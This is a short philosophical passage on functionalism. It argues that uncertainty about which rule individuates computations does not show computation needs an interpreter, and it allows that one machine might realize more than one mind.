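Not knowing which rule is right is different from there being no right rule. If one of them determines which systems have experiences, it does so whether or not anyone knows it, and our uncertainty doesn't support the claim that computation needs an interpreter. But if our preference is the only reason to choose one rule over another, functionalists can't use it to decide whether a machine is in pain. They would have to say that every grouping that survives the tests is a computation the machine really performs, and accept that one machine might have more than one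 mind.
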